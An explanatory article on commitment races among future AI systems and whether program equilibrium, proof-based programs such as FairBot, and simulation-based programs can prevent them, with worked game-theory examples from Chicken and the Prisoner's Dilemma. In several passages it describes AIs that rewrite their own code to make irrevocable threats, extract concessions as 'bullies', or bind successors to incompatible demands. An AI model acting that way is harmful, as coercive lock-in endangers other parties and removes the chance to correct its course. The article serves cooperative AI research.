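# Whether program equilibrium and conditional commitments can prevent commitment races

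## The race to commit first, and program equilibrium as a way out

In game theory, a player makes a commitment by visibly giving up some of its options before play begins. This can benefit the player. For example, a buyer might send an agent with irreversible orders to offer one price and no more. The seller must then accept that price or lose the sale, so the buyer may do better than if it were free to haggle. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces this observation to the economist Thomas Schelling's writings of 1956 and 1960.

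In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what others have bound themselves to. The danger is lock-in, where an agent learns that it committed to a bad policy but can no longer revise it. One proposed remedy is to make commitments readable and conditional, so that each party's action depends on the other's commitment. The standard model of such commitments is program equilibrium, in which each player hands its decision to a computer program that can read the other player's program. Researchers disagree about whether this removes the race, moves it elsewhere, or only makes its accidents less harmful.

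The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each either swerves or goes straight. In the table, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row goes straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A driver does better by going straight if the other will swerve (4 instead of 3), and by swerving if the other will go straight (1 instead of −10). A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Chicken has two in which neither driver randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and gets 4, while the other swerves and gets 1, so each driver prefers the equilibrium in which it goes straight. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain a point by going straight.

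Now suppose Row throws the steering wheel out of the window while Column is watching. Row will go straight whatever happens, so Column compares 1 with −10 and swerves. Row gets 4. If Column had done this first, Row would have got 1. But if both drivers throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash, and each gets −10.

### Why agents would commit while ignorant

*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, builds a general argument on this pattern. Kokotajlo is mainly worried about future AI systems that can rewrite their own code, but the reasoning applies to any "consequentialist". Kokotajlo uses the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions and gives no weight to history, including whether somebody's malicious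 behavior led to its present options.

Such an agent makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, since it then gains something and loses little. It also gives in to credible threats, because yielding is the better remaining option once a threat is in place, and it gives no weight to the unfairness of having to choose. Kokotajlo calls such agents "bullies" and "cowards". Reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, a child who hands over lunch money today can expect more demands tomorrow. The restraint weakens when the stakes are very high or when few others will hear of the outcome. Kokotajlo adds that the first to commit can have the advantage even in repeated games where reputation matters a good deal.

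When two such agents meet, the one that commits first largely controls the other. It can take the larger share of whatever they are dividing, or extract concessions by threatening harm. Commitment also works as a defense, because a bully gains nothing by threatening an agent that has credibly committed never to give in. So even an agent with no wish to exploit anyone has a reason to commit early.

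Whether an agent's choice comes "first" depends on what the agent has learned about the others' commitments by that point in its own timeline, not on clock time. Suppose one agent commits on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the second has neither heard of the first agent's commitment nor worked it out. The second agent has not moved second in Kokotajlo's sense, because its choice does not adapt to the first agent's. Conversely, an agent that correctly predicts a commitment nobody has yet made may already be adapting to it.

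Ignorance can therefore be an advantage. A driver who sees that the other car has no steering wheel has to swerve, so it can be better to throw out your own wheel without looking, provided the other driver looks. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest among agents that can observe or predict one another's reasoning, because they cannot bluff and because further thinking may reveal another agent's commitment, to which they would then yield. Some of these agents may choose to become "updateless", meaning that they stick to the policy that looked best before they learned the particulars of their situation. Kokotajlo likens that to making many commitments at once.

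The Chicken payoffs allow a rough calculation of the pressure. Let q be the probability that the other driver has already committed to going straight, unseen. If the other has not, it will notice a missing wheel and swerve. Committing blindly is then worth 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. The value of waiting depends on what the driver expects to happen next:

- If it expects two uncommitted drivers both to swerve, waiting is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and a blind commitment pays only when q is below 1/12.
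- If it expects the other driver to commit at the next opportunity, waiting is worth 1, and a blind commitment pays whenever q is below 3/14, a little over one in five.

An agent that expects a race will therefore accept a much larger risk of a crash. But the same numbers show that a driver who thinks the other has probably committed already should hold back, so a crash requires either bad luck or a misjudgment about who is ahead.

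Kokotajlo expects misjudgments, even though agents have a reason to learn and think more before doing anything drastic. Agents will weigh that reason against the reason to hurry, but each will do this for its own benefit, so they will commit much sooner than would be best for all of them together. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes, two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack, and the game ends as soon as somebody takes two. Both do better if the game lasts, but reasoning backward from the final turn leads the first player to take two bills immediately.

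Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make disastrous commitments, because the pressure to commit operates early, before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. For example, two agents could each resolve to punish unfair demands and find out too late that they mean different things by "unfair". He also responds to the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that people cannot make a lifelong, devastating commitment at will, whereas an AI system could do so by altering its code, and that people do fight, especially where no authority governs them. He concludes that the stakes justify far more thought than the problem has received, though he does not present disaster as the default outcome.

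### Conditioning on the commitment instead of the action

Throwing out a steering wheel commits a driver to a single action. A conditional commitment is a binding policy that makes one party's action depend on what the other party is committed to. Shops make something close to a conditional commitment when they advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's.

Promises of this kind can contradict each other or fail to determine a single outcome. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers that both advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players each promise to copy the other's action, more than one outcome satisfies both promises. The solution is to condition on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. The text of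 an advertisement exists before anyone works out a price from it, so if every permitted advertisement sets a price for every possible text of the competitor's, the two texts together determine both prices.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz carried out this idea with software. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program game begins with an ordinary game, such as Chicken, called the base game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read all the submitted programs, and it outputs an action in the base game or probabilities over actions. The players receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. Tennenholtz used a simple language without loops, so every program is certain to stop and give an answer.

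A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by replacing only its own. Things other than software, such as company bylaws and government constitutions, could also serve as programs as long as the other side can inspect them, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

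Tennenholtz's first result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Write a for the payoff from mutual cooperation, d for mutual defection, c for defecting against a cooperator and b for cooperating against a defector, with c > a > d > b. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so in the base game the only equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both players prefer a to d. Now let both submit this program, where P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs:

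```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets a. If one player switches to any other program, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets at most d, which is less than a. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium of the one-shot game.

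A player considering defection in the base game takes the other player's action as given, whereas in the program game it takes the other player's program as given, and that program's action changes if the player switches to a different program. This matching program is now called CliqueBot.

The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, J. V. Howard (1988) described the same strategy under the name MIRROR and printed a BASIC program that recognises its own text. J. V. Howard also noted that R. P. McAfee had reached the result independently in 1984. Nigel Howard had studied conditional strategies in 1971 through a hierarchy of "metagames", in which each level responds to the one below.

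### Which outcomes programs can sustain

Tennenholtz's second theorem extends the result to every finite game. It relies on the threat point, the payoff to which the other players can hold a player down, however well it responds. For player i,

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies, which may be random, sᵢ for player i's reply, and uᵢ for its payoff. In Chicken, the worst that Column can do to Row is to go straight. Row's best reply is to swerve, which yields 1. The threat point is therefore 1 for each driver.

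The theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player at least its threat point. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them through some choice of strategies, with each player randomising independently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate the theorem as an if-and-only-if condition, provided that the players may use only suitably restricted programs.

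To prove that every such payoff is attainable, Tennenholtz generalises the matching program to one that punishes deviation. All the players submit the same text, which contains each player's part in a chosen outcome and, for each player i, the strategies by which the others can hold i down to vᵢ. Each program compares the other players' texts with its own. If player i's text differs, the program plays its owner's part in punishing i. If all the texts match, it plays its owner's part in the chosen outcome. Identical programs can produce different actions for different players because the text refers to its owner by number. A player who switches to another program gains nothing, because it then gets at most its threat point, and the chosen outcome already gives it at least that much.

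The other half of the theorem is that no program equilibrium gives a player less than its threat point. With two players, this follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees each player a strategy, possibly a random one, that secures at least its threat point whatever the opponent does. A player can submit a program that ignores the other program's text and plays this strategy. If a pair of programs gave the player less, it would gain by switching to this safe program, so the pair could not be an equilibrium. In Chicken, the safe program is "always swerve", which never earns less than 1.

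### Chicken as a program game

The payoffs 4, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, 4 all meet the condition, so all three are program equilibria of Chicken. A crash is not, since −10 lies far below the threat point. For mutual swerving, both drivers submit:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN swerve
ELSE go straight
```

Two copies of this program swerve, and each driver gets 3. If one driver uses a different program, the other driver's copy goes straight, so the driver who switched gets at most 1. If the first branch instead makes driver 1 go straight and driver 2 swerve, driver 1 gets 4 and driver 2 gets 1. That is only driver 2's threat point, but driver 2 can't get more with any other program.

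Programs can also produce intermediate divisions. If driver 2 swerves and driver 1 goes straight with probability p, their payoffs are 3 − 2p and 3 + p respectively. Varying p from 0 to 1 covers every point on the line from (3, 3) to (4, 1), where driver 1's payoff is listed first. A program with the roles reversed covers the line from (3, 3) to (1, 4). Together, the two lines contain every efficient outcome of this game, meaning those where neither driver could do better without the other doing worse.

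In some other games, Tennenholtz's programs cannot reach the best equal payoff because they randomise independently and cannot toss a shared coin. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, the 2007 version of Kalai, Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives the example of two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10 and the other earns 0. If both enter, each earns 1, and if neither does, both earn 0. The best equal payoff that Tennenholtz's construction can reach is 2 7/9 each. Kalai and colleagues reach 5 each with commitment devices that include a jointly controlled lottery. Each player submits a random number, and the two numbers together determine which firm enters, so neither player can tilt the odds alone. In Chicken, such a lottery between payoffs of (4, 1) and (1, 4) would be worth only 2.5 to each driver, less than each gets when both swerve.

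Program equilibrium is attractive as an answer to commitment races because it removes the advantage of moving first. Kokotajlo's bully profits because it commits while the victim's choice is still open. In a program game, the players submit their programs simultaneously, and each program reads the other before either acts. The equivalent of throwing out the steering wheel is the program "always go straight", which earns −10 instead of 4 against the matching program. Seeing the opponent's commitment also stops being dangerous. A driver who sees a missing wheel can only give in, but a program that reads an aggressive opponent follows a rule its owner chose beforehand. The owner did not need to know what the other side would submit, and gained nothing by avoiding that knowledge.

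This protection depends on the program being binding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses nothing by punishing, because defection is its best action anyway. In Chicken, a driver whose matching program faces "always go straight" would much rather swerve and get a payoff of 1 than crash. The threat deters only if the driver cannot change the program's output at the last moment, so program equilibrium relies on the same ability to bind oneself that started the race.

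The steering-wheel outcome also remains possible. "Always go straight" against "always swerve" is still a program equilibrium because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, constant programs preserve every equilibrium of the base game in which no player randomizes. The theorem shows which outcomes programs can sustain once the players have submitted them, but not how players who prefer different outcomes would come to submit compatible programs. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their own construction needs "substantial coordination" before the players can do better than their threat points.

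## The view that programs able to reason about each other remove the need to rush

Early commitments are dangerous mainly because the agent may be wrong about the world. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one commenter argued that an agent can avoid this danger by making its commitment conditional on its current beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be false, the agent is free to act differently, so other agents have a reason to correct its mistakes. The agent can also add exceptions such as "unless I find an agent with commitment X", which protect it from learning about X too late. It doesn't need to have thought of X in advance, as long as agents who care about X can predict how it will react. The commenter saw a commitment as predictable behavior rather than a restriction on the agent. Kokotajlo replied that an agent must still choose which exceptions to make.

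In *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Jesse Clifton makes the related suggestion that an agent can commit now to a method of bargaining and settle the facts later. When it meets a partner, the two use what they know by then to agree on a model of the world, then apply a rule for choosing a bargain. Clifton mentions two such rules. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

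Suppose both drivers in Chicken think the payoff from a crash is -10 and later learn that it is -100. A driver who has committed to going straight can't use the new figure, but drivers who have committed to a bargaining method can. Clifton concedes that agents may accept different rules, which leaves an equilibrium selection problem in which several agreements are possible and the parties prefer different ones. But if the proposal works, agents no longer have to choose between committing early and learning more about the world.

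### Why exact matching is too fragile

These proposals need programs that can recognize a suitable partner. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of an AI that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other is committed to the same strategy. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks such commitments could help AIs cooperate, but warns that credible commitments could also lock in incompatible demands. Tennenholtz's matching program takes "the same strategy" to mean the same text, so programs written by different people can fail to recognize each other as suitable partners.

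*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) points out that two matching programs defect against each other even if they differ only in how they encode programs as numbers. A population of such programs would split into groups that cooperate internally but defect against each other. The result is even worse in Chicken. If two drivers submit the matching program from the previous section, but one adds a blank line, both cars go straight and each driver gets −10 instead of 3.

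A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and the program would still defect against a cooperative partner that wasn't listed. Barasz and colleagues therefore looked for programs that can determine on their own whether a partner will cooperate.

### How a proof-based program cooperates with itself

Their simplest example is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it:

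```
IF there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with me
THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can express statements about what a program does and what is provable. As long as everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

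Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is not obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates. The reasoning therefore seems circular, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Löb showed that, for any statement A, Peano Arithmetic can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can also prove A. So to prove A, it is enough to prove that if-then statement.

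Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. Write □A for "there is a proof of A". Barasz and colleagues' argument then runs as follows:

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, so □A implies B. In the same way, □B implies A.
2. If both □A and □B hold, then both A and B hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
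4. Combining these steps, □(A and B) implies "A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs therefore find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, and defects only if it finds none. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even use different systems of axioms, as long as these share enough logic for the argument to hold.

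FairBot provides the strongest reason to think that agents need not rush. Like the matching program, it removes the gain from committing to defection first, but an agent can adopt it without knowing how future partners will write their programs. An agent can also safely wait to study its partner, since it can still choose FairBot afterwards.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this extra test, PrudentBot needs Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise it could not prove that another program's search for a proof will fail. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against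 programs that always cooperate.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), a version of FairBot, considers only proofs of up to k characters. This limit seems to bring back the problem of circularity, because an endless chain in which one program proves that the other proves that the first proves something would never fit into k characters.

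Duclaux and colleagues report that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot nevertheless cooperate when k is large enough. The 2022 proof uses Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Roughly, the proof that the programs need describes the search without carrying it out. Writing down the number k takes only about log k characters, so the proof eventually fits within the limit as k grows.

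However, small changes to a program can change the outcome. CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") looks as reasonable as DupocBot, but two copies of it defect against each other because, by the same logic as before, each finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in the proof system they use, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

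The argument uses a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot and vice versa, and turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect. CupodBot then cooperates and gets the worst payoff in the game, even though it can read all of its opponent's code.

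Sometimes nobody knows what two programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it detects by searching for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. Against DupocBot this search fails, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within k characters, that a search through proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether it can depends on an open problem about the length of proofs. DupocBot's search is finite, but running it is impractical. Instead of running the searches, Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what the programs do and checked them with the proof assistant Lean.

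### Programs that run each other

Running the other program seems simpler than proving theorems about it. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld solved this by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking:

```
WITH PROBABILITY ε: cooperate
OTHERWISE: run the opponent's program against this one
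           and copy the action it takes
```

When two such programs meet, one may simulate the other, which simulates the first in turn, and so on. The chain stops at each level with probability ε, so it is certain to end, after an average of 1/ε runs. If ε is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6 percent. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that action, so both players are certain to cooperate, even if they use different values of ε.

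A large ε makes the program exploitable. For example, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma might get 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. An opponent that always defects would then get 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. This is more than the 3 it could get by cooperating only if ε is above 1/2.

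An opponent that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. The simulated run and the actual game use separate random draws, so the opponent may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game. If it cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

The opponent's payoff is 3 at q = 1, and its slope there is 1 − 3ε. If ε is above 1/3, the slope is negative, so the opponent gains by defecting occasionally. For example, when ε is 0.4, an opponent that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times out of six gets about 3.02. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff never exceeds 3. Two copies of the program are therefore a program equilibrium of this game exactly when ε is at most 1/3.

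Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer later extended the approach to games with more players and to a wider range of outcomes. They found that simulation-based programs can't achieve all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

The following table shows which of these programs cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming the proof-based programs can search long enough.

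| | Matching program | FairBot | PrudentBot | Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching program** | Only if identical | No | No | No |
| **FairBot** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **PrudentBot** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Oesterheld's program** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

FairBot and Oesterheld's program cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it is certain to cooperate if FairBot does. A proof that Oesterheld's program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, which would make the proven statement true.

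PrudentBot is stricter and cooperates only if it can prove that its partner defects against an unconditional defector. Oesterheld's program cooperates with such a defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects against it unless PrudentBot's author loosens the test. Programs that reason about behavior can cooperate with many more programs than the matching program can, but two programs designed for mutual cooperation may still fail to achieve it.

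### When programs can read only part of each other

All of these results assume that each program can read the other's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over its opponent's possible programs. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent. For example, if the opponent can only test a program on certain inputs, the player can change what the program does on other inputs.

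If both players can deviate undetectably, program equilibria without randomization produce exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria without randomization. Each player can switch to its best action without changing the opponent's response, so no program can reward or punish the choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. In Chicken, it leaves the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, which are the outcomes that drivers race to secure by throwing out their steering wheels.

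Duclaux and colleagues computed what happens at levels of transparency between none and full in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, and varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The signals reflected how similarly programs behave in one version and how similar their code is in the other. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full transparency. The probability a program requires is its level of caution.

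The researchers found the equilibria for each combination of transparency and caution, and simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. They found a sharp threshold in transparency. With signals about behavior and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

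More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution level of 0.5, full cooperation became possible at a transparency of 0.14 with signals about behavior and 0.07 with signals about code. At a caution level of 1, where programs cooperate only if they are certain, full cooperation required full transparency. Below these thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

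The thresholds suggest that agents can do without perfectly readable code if they accept some risk. The risk is that DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation once it has to act on a guess about its opponent. The numbers also depend on a small, hand-picked set of programs. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with a set of ten programs, 97.5 percent of simulated populations reached full cooperation, compared with 100 percent with the original set.

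### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to aim for because the game is symmetric and both players prefer it to mutual defection. The difficulty is trusting the other player to cooperate, and a program can establish that trust by proving what the other program will do or by simulating it.

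The same programs work in Chicken if "swerve" replaces "cooperate" and "go straight" replaces "defect". Two FairBots then both swerve, by the same proof, and neither driver can gain by switching to another program. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of Oesterheld's program are also an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2, because the slope of the opponent's payoff at q = 1 is 1 − 2ε.

But in Chicken, FairBot, like the matching program, crashes into a driver who always goes straight. Both drivers also have to write programs that look for mutual swerving, although each would rather go straight while the other swerves.

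## The view that the race returns in the choice of program

Someone still has to decide how a conditional commitment responds to the other party's commitment. Critics of the program approach think agents will rush this decision for the same reasons they would rush to make an unconditional commitment, such as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of Chicken.

Kokotajlo made this argument to the commenter who had suggested adding exceptions to commitments. He pointed out that a conditional commitment is a special case of a commitment, so the agent still has to choose one. Suppose an agent resolves to retaliate against threats, with some exceptions. Finding the right exceptions may take a long time, and meanwhile the agent may realize that a certain kind of agent will threaten it whatever it commits to. A "coward" in Kokotajlo's sense will then add an exception for that kind of agent, because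 retaliating would only make things worse. If it had fixed its list of exceptions sooner, the threatener might have had to adapt instead. The agent therefore still has a reason to stop thinking early.

The commenter answered that only humans and badly built AIs would add such an exception. Kokotajlo replied that agents following evidential decision theory would too. In this standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

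Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, writes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that conditional commitments seem to solve the problem of agents failing to plan for basic contingencies, but that each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other's. Agents that do this can end up with incompatible demands.

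For example, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold. If both drivers do so, neither gains by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment. The driver commits to acting on what they already believe, hoping the other driver will see the blindfold and adapt. A player in a program game can do the same by submitting a program that ignores the other program's text.

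### How two matching programs crash

By Tennenholtz's theorem, 4 for driver 1 and 1 for driver 2 is an equilibrium outcome of Chicken, and so is 3 for each. Suppose driver 1 wants the 4 and submits this program:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves
ELSE go straight
```

Driver 2 submits the earlier program for mutual swerving, which swerves if the texts match and otherwise goes straight.

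The texts differ, so both programs go straight and each driver gets −10. Neither driver was trying to cheat, and both would have preferred either agreement to a crash. But each program was written to punish the other driver for submitting a different text.

The proof-based programs of Barasz and colleagues can overcome differences in wording, but these two drivers disagree about the outcome itself. The table gives the payoffs, driver 1's first, if each driver submits a matching program for one of three outcomes.

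| | Driver 2 aims for 4, 1 | Driver 2 aims for 3, 3 | Driver 2 aims for 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 aims for 4, 1** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |
| **Driver 1 aims for 3, 3** | −10, −10 | 3, 3 | −10, −10 |
| **Driver 1 aims for 1, 4** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1, 4 |

No crash in this table is an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by switching to the other's program. But the drivers have to choose before they see each other's programs, and they prefer different agreements.

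This gives each driver a reason to settle on a program first and make it known. Let q be the probability that driver 1 submits the program for 4, 1, and suppose it otherwise submits the one for 3, 3. If driver 2 submits the program for 3, 3, it expects 3(1 − q) − 10q, or 3 − 13q. If it submits "always swerve" instead, it gets 1 either way, because both of driver 1's programs go straight when the texts differ. So once q exceeds 2/13, or about 15 percent, driver 2 does better by always swerving, and driver 1 then gets 4. Driver 1 therefore gains if driver 2 believes, before submitting a program, that driver 1 has probably settled on the greedier one.

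In Tennenholtz's model, the players submit their programs simultaneously, but agents in a commitment race may learn about each other at different times. If one driver submits "always go straight" and the other learns this before choosing a program, the other does best to submit "always swerve".

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, DiGiovanni made a similar objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of Barasz's coauthors. Yudkowsky had written that he developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with common knowledge about each other would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

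DiGiovanni replied that an equilibrium selection problem remains even in this game, because the other agent's program might defect unless you accept an outcome barely better for you than mutual defection. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. The other program could offer to toss a biased coin, so that it defects while you cooperate 60 percent of the time and you both cooperate otherwise. You would get 1.2 on average and the other player 4.2. Accepting is your best reply, because refusing would get you at most 1.

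DiGiovanni granted that agents can more easily coordinate on mutual cooperation in symmetric games. But in asymmetric games, several outcomes may each look like the obvious fair one. Agents in a commitment race also lack common knowledge before they choose their programs, so they can't rely on it to pick the same outcome.

### Two standards of fairness

The drivers could avoid a crash if both submitted the program for the fair outcome, but they may disagree about what is fair. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two agents that resolve to punish unfair demands end up at war because one judges demands by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

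The two standards can differ widely. For example, suppose two players can divide up to 10 units of payoff, but the second player can get at most 5. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

- Under the Nash solution, each player gets 5. If the second player gets x, the product of the two payoffs is x(10 − x), which is highest at x = 5.
- Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the first player gets 6.67 and the second 3.33. The first could get as much as 10 and the second only 5, so the first receives twice as much.

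If each player commits to the standard that favors it, the first demands 6.67 and the second demands 5. These total 11.67, but only 10 is available. Each player can defend its demand with a well-known principle, and neither sees itself as greedy, but both get 0 if neither gives way.

DiGiovanni thinks there is a substantial chance that more intelligent agents won't converge on one standard, because well-informed people still disagree about basic questions in decision theory. DiGiovanni also doubts that agents' decision procedures are linked so closely that one agent's excessive demand implies that the other will make one too. If they aren't, an agent that makes a fair demand doesn't thereby ensure that others who think alike will do the same.

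### Committing before the other side can check

Agents that can read each other's commitments may still read them too late. In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both act during this delay, they lock in demands totaling 120 percent of the resource before either learns of the other's demand.

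The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may fear that if it makes a conditional commitment, others will exploit its promise to back down. Suppose each AI demands 60 percent unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If an AI will then accept whatever the other side leaves, it gets 40 percent from a rival that demands 60 but only 10 percent from one that demands 90. The rival therefore has an incentive to demand more, so the AI may prefer an unconditional commitment.

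An agent could try to avoid this by backing down only when the other side didn't know that it would, so that nobody could deliberately exploit the promise. This idea undid the argument of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI). The post originally argued that agents are under little time pressure, because an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before reading the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too elaborate for others to simulate.

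Four days later, the author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that follows this advice has no reason not to make an exception for opponents who made an unconditional demand before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to them avoids a fight and can't have encouraged their demand. But if enough agents reason this way, those who commit in ignorance get what they demand while those who first study how others will respond do not, which restores the incentive to commit before learning more.

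The author still thought that carefully graded punishments could keep a small clash from becoming a disaster. In the post's example, two agents each demand 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51. If both end up with x percent, then x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, which gives x = 47. Together they destroy 6 percent of the pie instead of all of it.

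### Yudkowsky's probabilistic refusal

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He uses a version of the Ultimatum game in which two players can share $10, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. If Yudkowsky considered $5 fair and the other player demanded $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then expect slightly less than $5 (5/6 × $6), and so would gain nothing by demanding more than $5.

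The same method works for any demand above $5. If the demand is d dollars, the probability of agreeing must be slightly below 5/d. The table leaves out this small reduction.

| Demand | Probability of agreement | Demander's average payoff | Other player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 5/6 | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5.00 | $0.56 |

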